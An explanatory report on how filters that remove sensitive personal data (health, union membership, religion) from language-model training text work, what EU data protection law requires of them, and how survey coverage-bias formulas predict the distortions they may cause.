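# How Filtering Out Sensitive Categories of Data Changes What Language Models Know, Say and Value

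## What a filter on sensitive categories is and how it works

Developers train large language models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and discard some of it before training, including some text about sensitive subjects such as health and religion. One reason is data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to certain kinds of information about identifiable people, called special category data. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, lists these kinds as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. A sensitive-category filter is any rule or classifier (a program that sorts texts into classes) that keeps text out of training data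 because it touches on one of these categories.

A nurse, for example, might post on a public forum under her own name. She names her hospital and says that she has multiple sclerosis and that she joined the union last spring, after her manager refused to move her off night shifts during a relapse. The rest of the post is practical and covers what the union representative told the manager, how long the dispute took, how much the dues cost, and how a relapse feels nine hours into a shift.

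Her illness and her union membership are special category data, but most of the post is about how unions handle a dispute over shifts and about working with a chronic disease. That information would be just as useful if nobody knew who wrote it.

A personal-data filter targets statements about identifiable people. Ideally, it would remove the link between the nurse and the two protected facts but keep her advice. A topic filter removes text on a subject, whether or not the text identifies anyone, so one on illness would remove both the nurse's post and an anonymous patient leaflet.

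Both kinds of filter exist in fairly pure form. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) describes a detector built around the Japanese counterpart of special category data. A text counts only if it identifies a person and gives a fact about them of a kind listed in law. Hints, such as a record that someone borrowed books on religion, do not count. The Japanese list includes medical history and disability but not union membership, so only half of the nurse's disclosure would qualify. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an attempt to stop models from acquiring medical abilities, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving neighbouring fields such as biology. That filter treated medical text the same way whether or not it named anyone.

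In practice the line is less clean, because a filter that its builders meant for persons can behave like a filter on topics.

### Pretraining, post-training and guardrails

In pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training then teaches it to do both, to respond in a certain manner and to refuse some requests. Once the model is in use, the provider may add a guardrail, a separate classifier that blocks some inputs or outputs.

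In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) examine how governments and companies could use safety methods for censorship. They rate these stages by how deeply each changes a model. They describe the effect of pretraining filters as fundamental, the effect of post-training as persistent, and the effect of controls on the running system as superficial. A model cannot produce information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the user's prompt supplies it. Guardrails leave the model itself unchanged, and the provider can easily alter them.

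This affects how to interpret any test of a finished chatbot. If the chatbot says little about unions, it may have learned little about them in pretraining, it may have learned in post-training to decline, or a guardrail may be blocking answers the model would otherwise give.

### Where the nurse's post can drop out

The European Data Protection Board's consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) lists measures for every stage, from the choice of websites to the output of the finished system.

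Developers first choose which websites to download. *Development of an AI system*, a summary of French guidance from June 2025 by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the regulator CNIL recommends a default list of sites to exclude, with health forums among its examples. If the nurse wrote on a health forum, a developer who follows this advice never downloads her post or any others there, including anonymous ones. The same words on a general discussion board might well have entered the training data. Some projects are stricter. *Data Curation Pipeline* (de Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Dutch-English model GPT-NL is trained only on material that is openly licensed or whose providers have agreed to its use. An ordinary forum would probably fail that test whatever its subject.

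The next method uses word lists and patterns. Ball and Hackemann mention counting "dirty words" to find adult websites, and a list could also contain the names of diseases. Minamoto and colleagues describe a Japanese pipeline that combines rules for personal names and explicit sensitive terms with a simple statistical classifier. A rule that removed any text containing both a name and a sensitive term would remove the nurse's post, but also an interview in which a named neurologist explains multiple sclerosis.

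Regular expressions, by contrast, are search patterns for strings of a fixed format. The EDPB recommends them for data such as telephone and social security numbers. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out that they cannot recognise previously unseen names. Illness and union membership have no fixed format. Such a filter would delete the nurse's phone number, if she gave one, but leave her name next to both protected facts.

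In document filtering, a classifier scores each text as a whole, and the developer removes every text that scores above some threshold. The open model Apertus's developers use this method against toxic language, a purpose closely related to the filters discussed here. They drop the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages (*Apertus*, 2025). The French government's site for comparing chatbots applies the same all-or-nothing rule to personal data. A language model checks each conversation before publication, and one detection excludes the entire conversation, which happens to about 5% of them (*compar:IA*, 2026). *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) reports that training pipelines typically use detectors of personal data in this way too, to mark documents for removal. Such a rule would remove the nurse's entire post, including the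 details about dues and night shifts.

Token filtering removes or masks only the words concerned. In its simplest form, redaction, software replaces the nurse's name and hospital with placeholders and keeps the rest. Masking can also happen during training, and Rathi and Radford tried two versions. With loss masking, the unwanted tokens stay in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never processes them. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, but harmed ability in biology less.

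Choosing which tokens to filter is a separate problem. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a publicly available reference model to find passages with unusually low probability, such as passwords or private numbers often have, and suppresses learning from those passages alone. In fine-tuning experiments with synthetic code, the share of private values that an attacker could approximately extract when given the beginning fell from 66.3% to 2.3%. The method suits strings that are hard to guess, but it is less suited to protected information in predictable phrases such as "I joined the union".

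A filter that works on tokens, too, can remove either the person's identity or the subject being discussed. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), an annotated collection of court cases for testing anonymisation software, labels union membership and health as confidential attributes. A redaction tool that deleted everything with those labels would remove "multiple sclerosis" and "the union" from the nurse's post, leaving the story of someone with an unnamed condition who got help from an unnamed organisation.

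An output filter is a guardrail on the finished system. The model has already trained on the nurse's post and may have memorised parts of it. The filter can block an answer that connects her name with her illness. If it works by matching words such as "union member", it can also block an answer to someone asking what union membership costs.

### Precision, recall and the text that goes by mistake

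Two rates describe how well a filter separates the text it should remove from the text it should keep. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions in a test of Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

True positives (TP) are the number of items the detector flags correctly, false positives (FP) the number it flags wrongly, and false negatives (FN) the number it misses. Recall is the share of the protected material that the filter removes. Precision is the share of the removed material that needed removing.

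Suppose 1% of the documents in a corpus contain protected personal facts, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a corpus of one million documents, 10,000 contain protected facts, and the classifier removes 9,000 of them. It also removes 49,500 of the other 990,000. In total it removes 58,500 documents, or 5.85% of the corpus, and only about 15% of those contain protected facts. This share (the precision) is low because the 5% error rate applies to a group 99 times as large as the one the filter is for. To raise precision to 90% while still catching 90% of the protected documents, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall to about 0.1%.

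Low precision is common in real systems. In the test just mentioned, Presidio found every date, but its precision was 0.13, so most of what it masked as dates were not dates. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined tutoring transcripts that a data provider had already redacted. In 3,015 of the 4,648 redacted messages (65%), the provider's system had redacted something that was not personal data. It had also missed 159 names. Both results concern filters for ordinary identifiers, not special category data.

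Minamoto and colleagues started with 2.61 million Japanese web texts, found a person's name in 1.06 million of them, and used two small language models to pick out the texts with protected facts. In a manual check of 100 detections per method, 32% of one model's detections were correct, compared with 11% of the other's. The share rose to 55% for texts that both models flagged, counting only the less precise model's high-confidence detections. The researchers then had a much larger model relabel those texts and used them to train faster classifiers for medical history, crime and disability.

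The best of these classifiers, a neural network called ModernBERT, scored above 0.95 on every measure when tested on held-back parts of its training set. The researchers then ran the classifiers on the wider corpus, and two annotators read 50 of the detected texts per category. The table gives the average shares, with a range where the annotators differed. The last row is for a large general-purpose model with no special training for the task.

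| Classifier | Protected fact about a person | Same subject, no such fact | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, working from word frequencies | 22–23% | 65–69% | 9–13% |
| ModernBERT | 45–47% | 47–51% | 3–6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69–71% | 19–23% | 9–10% |

Fewer than half of ModernBERT's detections contained what it was supposed to find, and nearly all the others discussed medical care, crime or disability without exposing anyone. The large model did much better, but running it over a whole corpus is very expensive. Even ModernBERT would need more than a month on eight graphics processors to process 184 million texts. LightGBM could do it within a day on eight ordinary processor cores, so the researchers preferred the faster models.

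The errors cluster around the subject because subject words are easy to detect. The words that most influenced LightGBM included "hospital", "cancer" and "symptom" for medical history, and "arrest" and "trial" for crime. A hospital's page on chemotherapy contains such words but doesn't describe a patient. Detecting whether a text describes a patient is much harder, because the name and the diagnosis may be far apart and the classifier has to establish that they belong together. The training data made things worse because its negative examples were texts that both small models had classified as harmless, which may have left out many of the borderline cases.

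Suppose that, in the worked example, 8% of the million documents deal with the sensitive subjects without containing a protected fact, and that nine in ten of the wrong flags fall on them. The filter then removes 44,550 of these 80,000 documents, so their retention rate (the share of a given kind of text that survives a filter) is 44%. The rate for the 910,000 documents on other subjects is 99.5%. The 8% is an assumption, but the nine in ten is roughly what the annotators found for ModernBERT. If the lost documents also come mainly from certain groups of writers, the surviving text misrepresents those groups, an error survey statisticians call coverage bias.

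The Japanese study has no figures for unions. Judging from how the medical classifier behaved, a classifier trained on posts by union members would presumably rely on mentions of dues, strike ballots and shop stewards, which are just as frequent in a guide to labour law.

### Knowledge, stance and willingness to discuss

A filter can change a model's knowledge, its stances and its willingness to discuss a subject, and each needs a separate test. Knowledge is what the model can state correctly about the subject. A stance is a tendency to support or oppose a position that holds across many wordings of the question. Willingness to discuss is how often the model gives a substantive answer instead of refusing, deflecting or giving only generalities.

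Suppose the nurse's colleagues at another hospital are about to vote on whether to form a union, and one of them asks a chatbot how the vote works and whether a union would be good for them. One model answers readily and presents both sides fairly but gets the voting rules wrong, which is a failure of knowledge. Another explains the rules correctly but dwells on dues and strikes however the question is put, which is a stance, though one such answer would not be enough to establish it. A third knows labour law well and leans neither way when it does answer, but it mostly replies that joining a union is a personal decision and suggests talking to the personnel department.

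Testers can easily mistake one of these for another. A refusal looks like ignorance if they score only open answers, so they also need a format that makes it hard to avoid answering. Rathi and Radford, for instance, gave their filtered models both multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and open questions about health.

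## What data protection law asks for and what developers say they remove

Article 9 of the GDPR protects information about both the nurse's illness and her union membership. It prohibits anyone from processing such special category data unless one of the exceptions in its second paragraph applies. Processing includes collecting and storing, so the rule covers a developer who only downloads the nurse's post. The EDPB, the body in which the EU's national data protection authorities sit, explains in its guidelines on web scraping that a developer who relies on an exception also needs one of the general legal bases in Article 6, which apply to all personal data.

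The prohibition in Article 9 of the GDPR applies only to personal data. A leaflet on strike ballots that identifies nobody contains no personal data, so the GDPR does not restrict its use in training. If a dataset mixes personal and other data, the regulation governs only the personal part. Article 9 does not require developers to remove text merely because it discusses unions, religion or illness.

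The protected part is wide, though, because the article covers data "revealing" a protected fact as well as data that state it. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put declarations of interests online (case C-184/20). It held that the name of a spouse or partner in these declarations is special category data, because readers can infer someone's sexual orientation from it. A filter that followed this ruling would have to flag a post in which the nurse never mentions a union but complains about the turnout at her branch meeting. The Japanese detector described earlier does not flag such hints.

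In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21), the court held that a company that collects sensitive and ordinary data together, and cannot separate them at the time of collection, needs an exception for the whole block if it contains even one sensitive item. A web crawl is a good example of such collection.

### The exceptions

Explicit consent is the most obvious exception, but it is the least useful for scraping. Developers have no direct relationship with the people whose posts they download, and the EDPB thinks they most probably could not identify each person and ask for consent. They also may not infer consent from the absence of a robots.txt file, which websites use to tell crawlers to stay away.

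The exception for data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public" is more promising. The nurse wrote under her own name on an open forum, so the exception probably covers her own diagnosis. If she adds that a colleague has depression, the exception does not cover that sentence, because the colleague published nothing. In the Meta case, the court also required that the user had clearly chosen, for instance through privacy settings, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. To apply this exception, a filter would need information about who wrote a statement, whom it describes and who was able to read it, and text in a training corpus rarely includes all of that.

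The GDPR also makes an exception for non-profit bodies with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim, so a union may keep a list of its members and a church may record who attends. The exception covers only data about members, former members and people in regular contact with the organisation, and the organisation may not disclose that data outside without their consent. It therefore doesn't allow a developer to train a model on what these organisations write about their members.

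For most scraped text that mentions a named person's illness, religion or union membership, developers therefore cannot be sure that any exception applies. Read literally, the prohibition would make large crawls of the European web very hard to justify. Much of the recent legal argument is about how to avoid that result.

### GC and Others and the web scraping guidelines

The EDPB's solution relies on a judgment about search engines. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, September 2019), four people wanted Google to remove links from the results of searches for their names. One link led to a newspaper article that identified one of the four as a public relations officer of the Church of Scientology, and others concerned politics or criminal proceedings. A search engine indexes such pages without first checking their contents. If Article 9 applied in full, its operator would have to check every page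 in advance.

The court called the processing of special category data a particularly serious interference with privacy. It held that the prohibition on such processing binds a search engine's operator, but only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator must examine a link when the person concerned asks for its removal.

The EDPB considers this reasoning potentially relevant to special category data that end up in a training set by accident. It calls such data incidental and residual, meaning that the developer has no intention of processing them but some get through despite preventive measures. A developer who wants to rely on the judgment has to show four things:

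- the processing resembles that of a search engine in relevant respects
- it involves special category data only incidentally and residually, never on purpose
- it is difficult or impossible to assess whether and how far the data include special categories, and so to prevent their collection
- the developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the dissemination of such data.

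Paragraph 74 of the guidelines sets out the minimum that the last condition requires.

| Stage | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Before collection | Define precise criteria, filter out special category data and exclude certain kinds of website that structurally contain such data |
| After collection | Delete special category data immediately or as soon as anyone identifies them, including on a plausible request from the person concerned |
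| During development | Prevent extraction of such data from the model, test its resistance to privacy attacks and add output filters |
| After development | Monitor outputs constantly. If protected data appear, stop them, for example with stronger output filters or by restricting certain prompts or functions |

For the longer term, the EDPB wants developers to consider machine unlearning, which aims to remove specific data from a model already trained on it.

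This is stricter than the court's requirement that search engines act when someone complains. The EDPB wants filters in place before any complaint and treats them as one of the conditions for relief from the full prohibition.

The condition about intention oddly makes the law stricter for developers who set out to cover a health topic well. A developer that scrapes the open web broadly and filters out what health data it can find can describe any that remains as incidental. One that deliberately collects patients' accounts of living with multiple sclerosis, so that its model knows the disease well, needs a proper exception, such as explicit consent, or has to remove identities so thoroughly that the text stops being personal data.

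For now, the error rates in the Japanese study support a developer's claim that it cannot find everything. But the EDPB expects developers to follow the state of the art, so the condition about difficulty will presumably become harder to meet as detectors improve.

*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), an article on the legal blog Privacy World, criticises the guidelines for not always adjusting their requirements to limits that the EDPB itself accepts. These limits are that a developer may not know what it has collected, that a trained model cannot easily be made to unlearn data, and that some of the assessments are partly for other authorities and courts to make. The criticism is fair for the duty to delete data "as soon as it is identified", because what that duty requires in practice depends entirely on how hard the developer looks.

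The guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB adopted them for consultation on 7 July 2026, and its consultation page gave 30 October as the closing date. In mid-November that page still listed only the first version. The guidelines cover only scraping by private organisations, so they do not directly address a university or ministry that builds a model.

### From protected persons to excluded subjects

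Most of paragraph 74 concerns statements about people. A developer could satisfy the duty to delete by removing either the two protected facts or the nurse's name and everything else that identifies her. The guidelines do not require the developer to delete the rest of her post. Elsewhere they list anonymisation and pseudonymisation among the possible measures.

Excluding a website, by contrast, removes everything on it. The guidelines suggest excluding sites that by their nature contain certain data, such as sites used mainly by minors and sites with data about vulnerable people.

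Paragraph 66(b) goes further and suggests that developers leave out certain websites that are particularly intrusive because of "the sensitivity of their subject matter". This criterion depends on a site's subject, regardless of whether anyone on the site is identifiable, so it is a topic filter by this report's definitions, even though its purpose is to protect people. The French regulator's advice to exclude health forums by default also describes a topic filter.

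Paragraph 66(b) carries less legal weight than its wording may suggest, because it appears in the EDPB's discussion of legitimate interest rather than of Article 9. Legitimate interest is the legal basis in Article 6 on which private developers mostly rely. It requires the developer to weigh its own interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. If the result is unfavourable to the developer, it can add safeguards to change the result, and excluding sensitive websites is one that the EDPB suggests. The EDPB warns against confusing such safeguards with duties that the GDPR imposes anyway.

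Developers may still have a strong incentive to block whole websites. A list of blocked domains costs little to apply and is easy to show to a regulator, whereas a classifier that separates the nurse's diagnosis from her advice is expensive and makes many mistakes. The guidelines do not say whether to exclude the websites of unions, churches or political parties, so a cautious developer has to decide whether a members' forum counts as intrusive. It risks more by keeping the forum than by dropping it.

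Developers must also be able to demonstrate that their measures effectively prevent the collection and dissemination of special category data, and must verify this regularly. In the terms of the previous section, a regulator would want to see high recall. The paragraphs on special categories contain no matching requirement for precision, so a filter that removed every page containing the word "union" could do well on the EDPB's test.

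The guidelines also mention restricting certain prompts as one response to a leak. Such a restriction can end up blocking whole topics instead of information about particular people, as easily as an output filter that matches words can.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to settle part of this by changing the GDPR. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One part postponed deadlines in the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, and has been in force since July 2026. Another part, which would change the GDPR, is still under negotiation.

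The Commission proposed two relevant provisions. Article 88c would state that developers can rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop and operate AI. A paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, describes the second, a new exception to the prohibition on processing special category data in Articles 9(2)(k) and 9(5). SealMetrics' *AI Act Amendments*, a software vendor's documentation, summarises the conditions. The exception would cover only residual processing, and developers would have to take technical measures to avoid collecting special category data, keep data to a minimum, and remove or protect any special category data they still find.

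In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to another part of the package, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the regulators feared the consequences for pseudonymised data, and that the member states also rejected the change. There was less disagreement over special categories. In an early note, the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested expressly limiting the new exception to incidental and residual processing, and said this was in line with the joint opinion.

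EU governments agreed on a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), special categories of data may be present in training data only incidentally and as a residue, and a company may not collect them on purpose. If it finds such data, it must delete them. Where deletion is technically impossible, it must keep them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

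This would change filtering less than one would expect from the political argument. Developers would still have to try to keep special category data out, and would have to act on any they found. They would gain legal certainty, because they would presumably no longer need to argue that training a model resembles running a search engine. The law would still distinguish deliberate from accidental collection, and anyone who sets out to gather personal accounts of illness or union work would still be at a disadvantage.

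The mandate is not law. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart in early October. According to Cornelißen, Parliament's position is expected in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then have to negotiate a common text. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the governments of Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, although Germany's known objections concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, among other things.

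### The dispute over a duty to filter

Companies that train models make two arguments against strict exclusion. The first is practical. As SealMetrics puts it, nobody can guarantee that a large dataset contains no special category data, because ordinary text can reveal an illness or a political opinion.

The other concerns quality and fairness. When Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on public posts by adult users in the EU, it argued that models need varied data to understand the nuances of European communities. The same reasoning applies to special categories of data, since a model trained on little writing by people with chronic illnesses or members of religious minorities may serve them badly. Meta has an obvious interest in this argument, because it owns the platforms and saves money and avoids legal trouble if it can use the posts freely. The argument may still be right,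 and part of it can be tested.

The EDPB concedes that it is "not obvious" how a developer can account for everything in a huge scraped dataset, but it does not accept size as an excuse for non-compliance. In its view, scraping more websites increases the interference with privacy. It does not object to large training sets as such, because the principle of data minimisation forbids only personal data that the developer does not need.

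noyb's *AI* (2026) attacks the Council's mandate more broadly. noyb, an organisation founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, brings data protection complaints against technology companies. It objects above all to Article 88bis, the Council's version of the Commission's Article 88c. According to noyb, the text automatically assumes that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for people who were never its customers and for posts they wrote decades ago. It also considers the added safeguards empty, because they repeat duties that apply anyway. Cornelißen reads the same article more mildly and expects the case-by-case balancing to remain, because it is part of the legal basis to which the article refers. The two readings differ on whether a developer would still have to show that its interest prevails, and the courts would probably have to decide that if the wording survived.

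In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, urged governments to reject Article 88bis, arguing that it lets large technology companies exploit students' and educators' data. Unions have reason to care about both privacy and the effects of filtering, since members can lose their jobs if their membership is exposed, and a chatbot with little information about unions is of little use to someone thinking of joining one.

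Much of the disagreement disappears once information that identifies a person is treated separately from information about a subject. The fairness argument is a good reason to keep the nurse's account of working through a relapse, but a poor reason to keep her name beside it. The regulators' argument supports removing the link between her name and her illness, but gives little reason to block a whole forum. The remaining disagreement is about cost, because reliably separating the two kinds of information takes better detectors or more human work than developers have so far been willing to pay for.

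The EDPB also says that large-scale scraping can have a chilling effect, in which people who feel watched censor themselves. This complicates the fairness argument. If patients stop describing their symptoms in public because a company may train on what they write, later models lose that text even without a filter.

### What developers disclose

Little public information is available about the filters developers actually use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the company Reflection, describes a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its safety section says that automated filters detected, removed or redacted content, including "categories of personal data" that Reflection considered unnecessary for training or undesirable for integrity reasons. Reflection also scrubbed sensitive personally identifiable information from all pretraining data and filtered out not-safe-for-work material.

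The passage does not list the categories, so readers cannot tell whether they include health or union membership, or only things like passport numbers. It also does not explain when the software removed a whole document and when it redacted a few words, or give figures for how much text Reflection lost in this way.

The missing figures stand out because the same report gives precise figures for other filters. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates. It then tested a widely used set of quality rules for web text on the technical text it had selected for Beam. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in mathematics, in code, and in science and engineering, so Reflection sorted the pages by field first and used different filters for each. Reflection could measure in the same way how much text about illness, religion or trade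 unions a personal-data filter removes.

Google's model card for Gemma 3, an open model from 2025, is even briefer. Google says it used automated techniques to filter certain personal information and other sensitive data out of the training sets. The card does not define "sensitive", which could refer to the categories in Article 9, to bank details or to both.

Neither Beam's safety section nor the Gemma card reports removing text simply because it is about unions, religion or politics. Disclosures from two companies are not enough to conclude that no developer does this. They are also too vague to rule out that these companies' filters remove such text by accident. The Japanese results make accidental removal plausible, at least for medical text.

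The EDPB's transparency rules would not necessarily fill the gap. Under them, a developer should publish the categories of personal data it processes and, as far as possible, the sources it scraped, preferably in searchable form. From this record of what was collected, a reader could see that a certain health forum was missing, but not how many health pages a classifier had discarded from the listed sites.

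*compar:IA* gives a clearer account, though of a different kind of data. The French government's project publishes people's conversations with chatbots and their votes on which answer was better. Developers use such material mainly after pretraining. Of 25 survey respondents who had requested access to the data, about a third said they used it to train models. The project drops whole conversations, about 5% of the total, instead of masking only the words concerned. Masking can miss identifying details or distort the meaning, and the project found these risks still too high.

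Even this unusually open project does not break the 5% down by subject, so readers cannot work out the retention rate for health from the published total. Suppose the filter checks 100,000 conversations and removes 5,000, and that 3,200 of those checked are about health, roughly the share of health among the project's topic labels. If the filter removes health conversations at the same rate as all others, the retention rate for health is 95%. If one in five of the removed conversations is about health, the rate falls to about 69%.

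The compar:IA project reports that law and healthcare are sparsely represented in its data. It attributes this to users, many of whom are reluctant to enter confidential or regulated matters because they know the government may publish what they type. This resembles the self-censorship that worries the EDPB, and it means that a shortage of health conversations is not by itself evidence of a harsh filter. Separating the two causes would require comparing the data before and after filtering, which is possible for compar:IA because the project makes its raw dataset available for research on request.

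## What survey statistics predicts when part of a population is left out

Survey researchers have long studied how estimates change when some people have no chance of taking part. The same mathematics applies to filtering training data, because a filter gives some documents no chance of reaching the model.

Suppose a US health agency in 2005 wants to know what share of adults have no health insurance, and calls random landline numbers to find out. The target population is the group the agency wants to learn about, here all US adults. The sampling frame is the list or procedure from which it draws people to interview, here households with a landline. Adults who have only a mobile phone, or no phone, are in the target population but not in the frame, a gap called undercoverage. Calling more landlines would not reduce this gap, and the agency could not detect it from the answers.

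A survey that calls only landlines misses people who differ from those it reaches. In 2004–2005, 14.8% of people with a landline had no health insurance, compared with 31.1% of people with only a mobile phone and 43.9% of people with no phone, according to *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, an article on measurement in health research. A landline survey would therefore have undercounted the uninsured.

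A simple formula gives the size of the error, which is the coverage bias:

bias = share left out × (mean of those covered − mean of those left out)

For a yes-or-no question like this one, the mean is the percentage who answer yes. In 2005, 8.4% of US households had only mobile phones. If we leave aside people with no phone and treat shares of households as shares of people, the bias is 0.084 × (14.8 − 31.1), or about −1.4 percentage points. By 2012, the share of mobile-only households had risen to 40.6%, and the uninsured rates were 15.1% with a landline and 27.9% without. The bias grew to about −5.2 points, even though the gap between the two groups narrowed, because many more people were outside the frame.

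The same missing people can bias the answers to different questions by different amounts, and even in different directions. *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users* (Hsia, Zhao and Town, 2020) used the formula to estimate how moving a US telephone health survey of 402,578 people to the web would bias its results. After weighting, 15.0% of respondents had not used the internet in the previous month. Without them, the survey would underestimate fair or poor health by 3.5 percentage points and smoking by 0.7 points, but overestimate binge drinking by 1.4 points, because binge drinking is more common among internet users.

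The share of people missing is a poor guide to the error on its own. Almost half of the respondents aged 75 or older were offline, yet leaving them out would lower the estimated smoking rate for that age group by only 1.3 points, since few people that old smoke. The error in a subgroup can also run in the opposite direction from the overall error. Among people without a high school diploma, internet users smoked more than non-users, so a web survey would overestimate smoking in that group by 3.7 points while underestimating it overall.

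### A filter on text about unions

Suppose a developer has downloaded 100,000 documents about unions. Union members wrote 40,000 of them, and employers, journalists, lawyers and others wrote the remaining 60,000. Each document has a score for its stance on unions, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (supportive). The members' documents average +0.5 and the others average 0, so the mean of the whole collection is +0.2.

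The developer then applies a filter meant to catch personal disclosures. It removes 70% of members' documents, because members often mention their own membership, and 10% of non-members' documents. These rates are assumptions. Within each group, the filter removes supportive and hostile documents at the same rate. The table compares the result with the average result of removing the same number of documents at random.

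| | Before | After the filter | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| By union members | 40,000 | 12,000 | 26,400 |
| By others | 60,000 | 54,000 | 39,600 |
| Total | 100,000 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Members' share | 40% | 18% | 40% |
| Mean stance | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The filter removes 34% of the collection. Members wrote 28,000 of the 34,000 removed documents, so the removed documents have a mean stance of 0.412, while the surviving documents have a mean of 0.091. The formula gives 0.34 × (0.091 − 0.412) = −0.109, which equals the change from 0.20 to 0.091.

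Removing the same amount of text at random does not change the expected mean. If every member's document scores exactly +0.5 and every other document exactly 0, random removal would typically shift the mean by about 0.0006, and the filter shifts it almost 200 times as far.

A model trained on the randomly reduced collection might know less about unions because it had less to learn from. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one therefore mixes the effect of which documents were removed with the effect of having less data, unless the researchers also train a model on a random subset the same size as the filtered data.

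### Three formulas for one error

The formula above requires the mean of the removed documents, which outsiders rarely know. They may have some idea of how often a filter removes different kinds of text, and in that case another form is more convenient:

bias = Cov(p, Y) / mean of p

Here p is the probability that a document survives the filter, and Y is its stance. Cov is their covariance, which measures whether p and Y rise and fall together and equals the mean of p × Y minus the product of their separate means. In the example, p is 0.3 for members' documents and 0.9 for the others, with a mean of 0.66. The mean of p × Y is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, and the product of the means is 0.66 × 0.20 = 0.132. The covariance is therefore 0.06 − 0.132 = −0.072, and dividing it by the mean of p gives −0.072 / 0.66 = −0.109.

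If a text's probability of surviving the filter is unrelated to its stance, the covariance is zero and so is the expected bias in the mean, however much text the filter removes.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split the same error into three factors:

bias = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

- ρ is the data defect correlation, the correlation between Y and a variable that is 1 for documents in the sample and 0 for the rest. It measures how selective the filter is with respect to stance.
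- f is the share of the population in the sample. The square root is zero when the sample includes everything and grows without limit as f approaches zero.
- σ is the standard deviation of Y in the whole population. If every document had the same stance, σ would be zero, and one document would be enough to find the mean.

With the simplified scores, the union example has ρ = −0.620, f = 0.66 and σ = 0.245. The square root is 0.718, and multiplying it by ρ and σ again gives a bias of −0.109. If stances vary within each group, σ is larger and ρ is closer to zero by the same factor, so the bias stays the same.

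It takes only a few lines of algebra to show that the three forms agree. Let R be 1 for each document that survives and 0 for each that does not, so that the mean of R is f. The mean stance of the survivors is the mean of R × Y divided by f. Subtracting the overall mean of Y leaves Cov(R, Y) / f, which is the covariance form with actual outcomes in place of probabilities. (With probabilities, it gives the expected bias, and in a large collection the difference is negligible.)

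A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives √((1 − f) / f), which yields Meng's formula. The first formula follows because the overall mean is f times the survivors' mean plus (1 − f) times the removed documents' mean. Subtracting the overall mean from the survivors' mean leaves (1 − f) times the difference between the survivors' mean and the removed documents' mean.

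All three concern the mean, but undercoverage can also distort measures of spread and of how variables relate to each other. *Coverage bias in variances, associations, and total error* (2010) points this out in a study of US telephone surveys that exclude people with only mobile phones. In the union example, the filtered collection is less favourable to unions, and its documents also disagree less with each other, as the standard deviation of stance falls from 0.245 to 0.193.

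### Who would be missing

The union example assumes that the filter removes more text by members than by others. There is some reason to expect this, because such filters target protected facts about identifiable people. The nurse's post contains two such facts, while a personnel department's guide to union membership, a hospital's leaflet on multiple sclerosis and an encyclopedia entry on fasting contain none.

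This suggests that filters on personal disclosure remove what members, patients and believers write about themselves and leave what institutions write about them. Only counts of the text that filters actually remove can confirm this hypothesis.

The hypothesis could easily fail for some filters. The Japanese detector described earlier requires a person's name, so it would miss a pseudonymous post that begins "I joined the union last spring" but flag a newspaper profile of a named union leader. Such a filter might remove more journalism and biography than personal testimony. A rule that excludes health forums, however, removes almost exclusively posts by patients and the people who talk to them. The hypothesis is most plausible for excluded websites and for classifiers that have learned to flag confessional wording.

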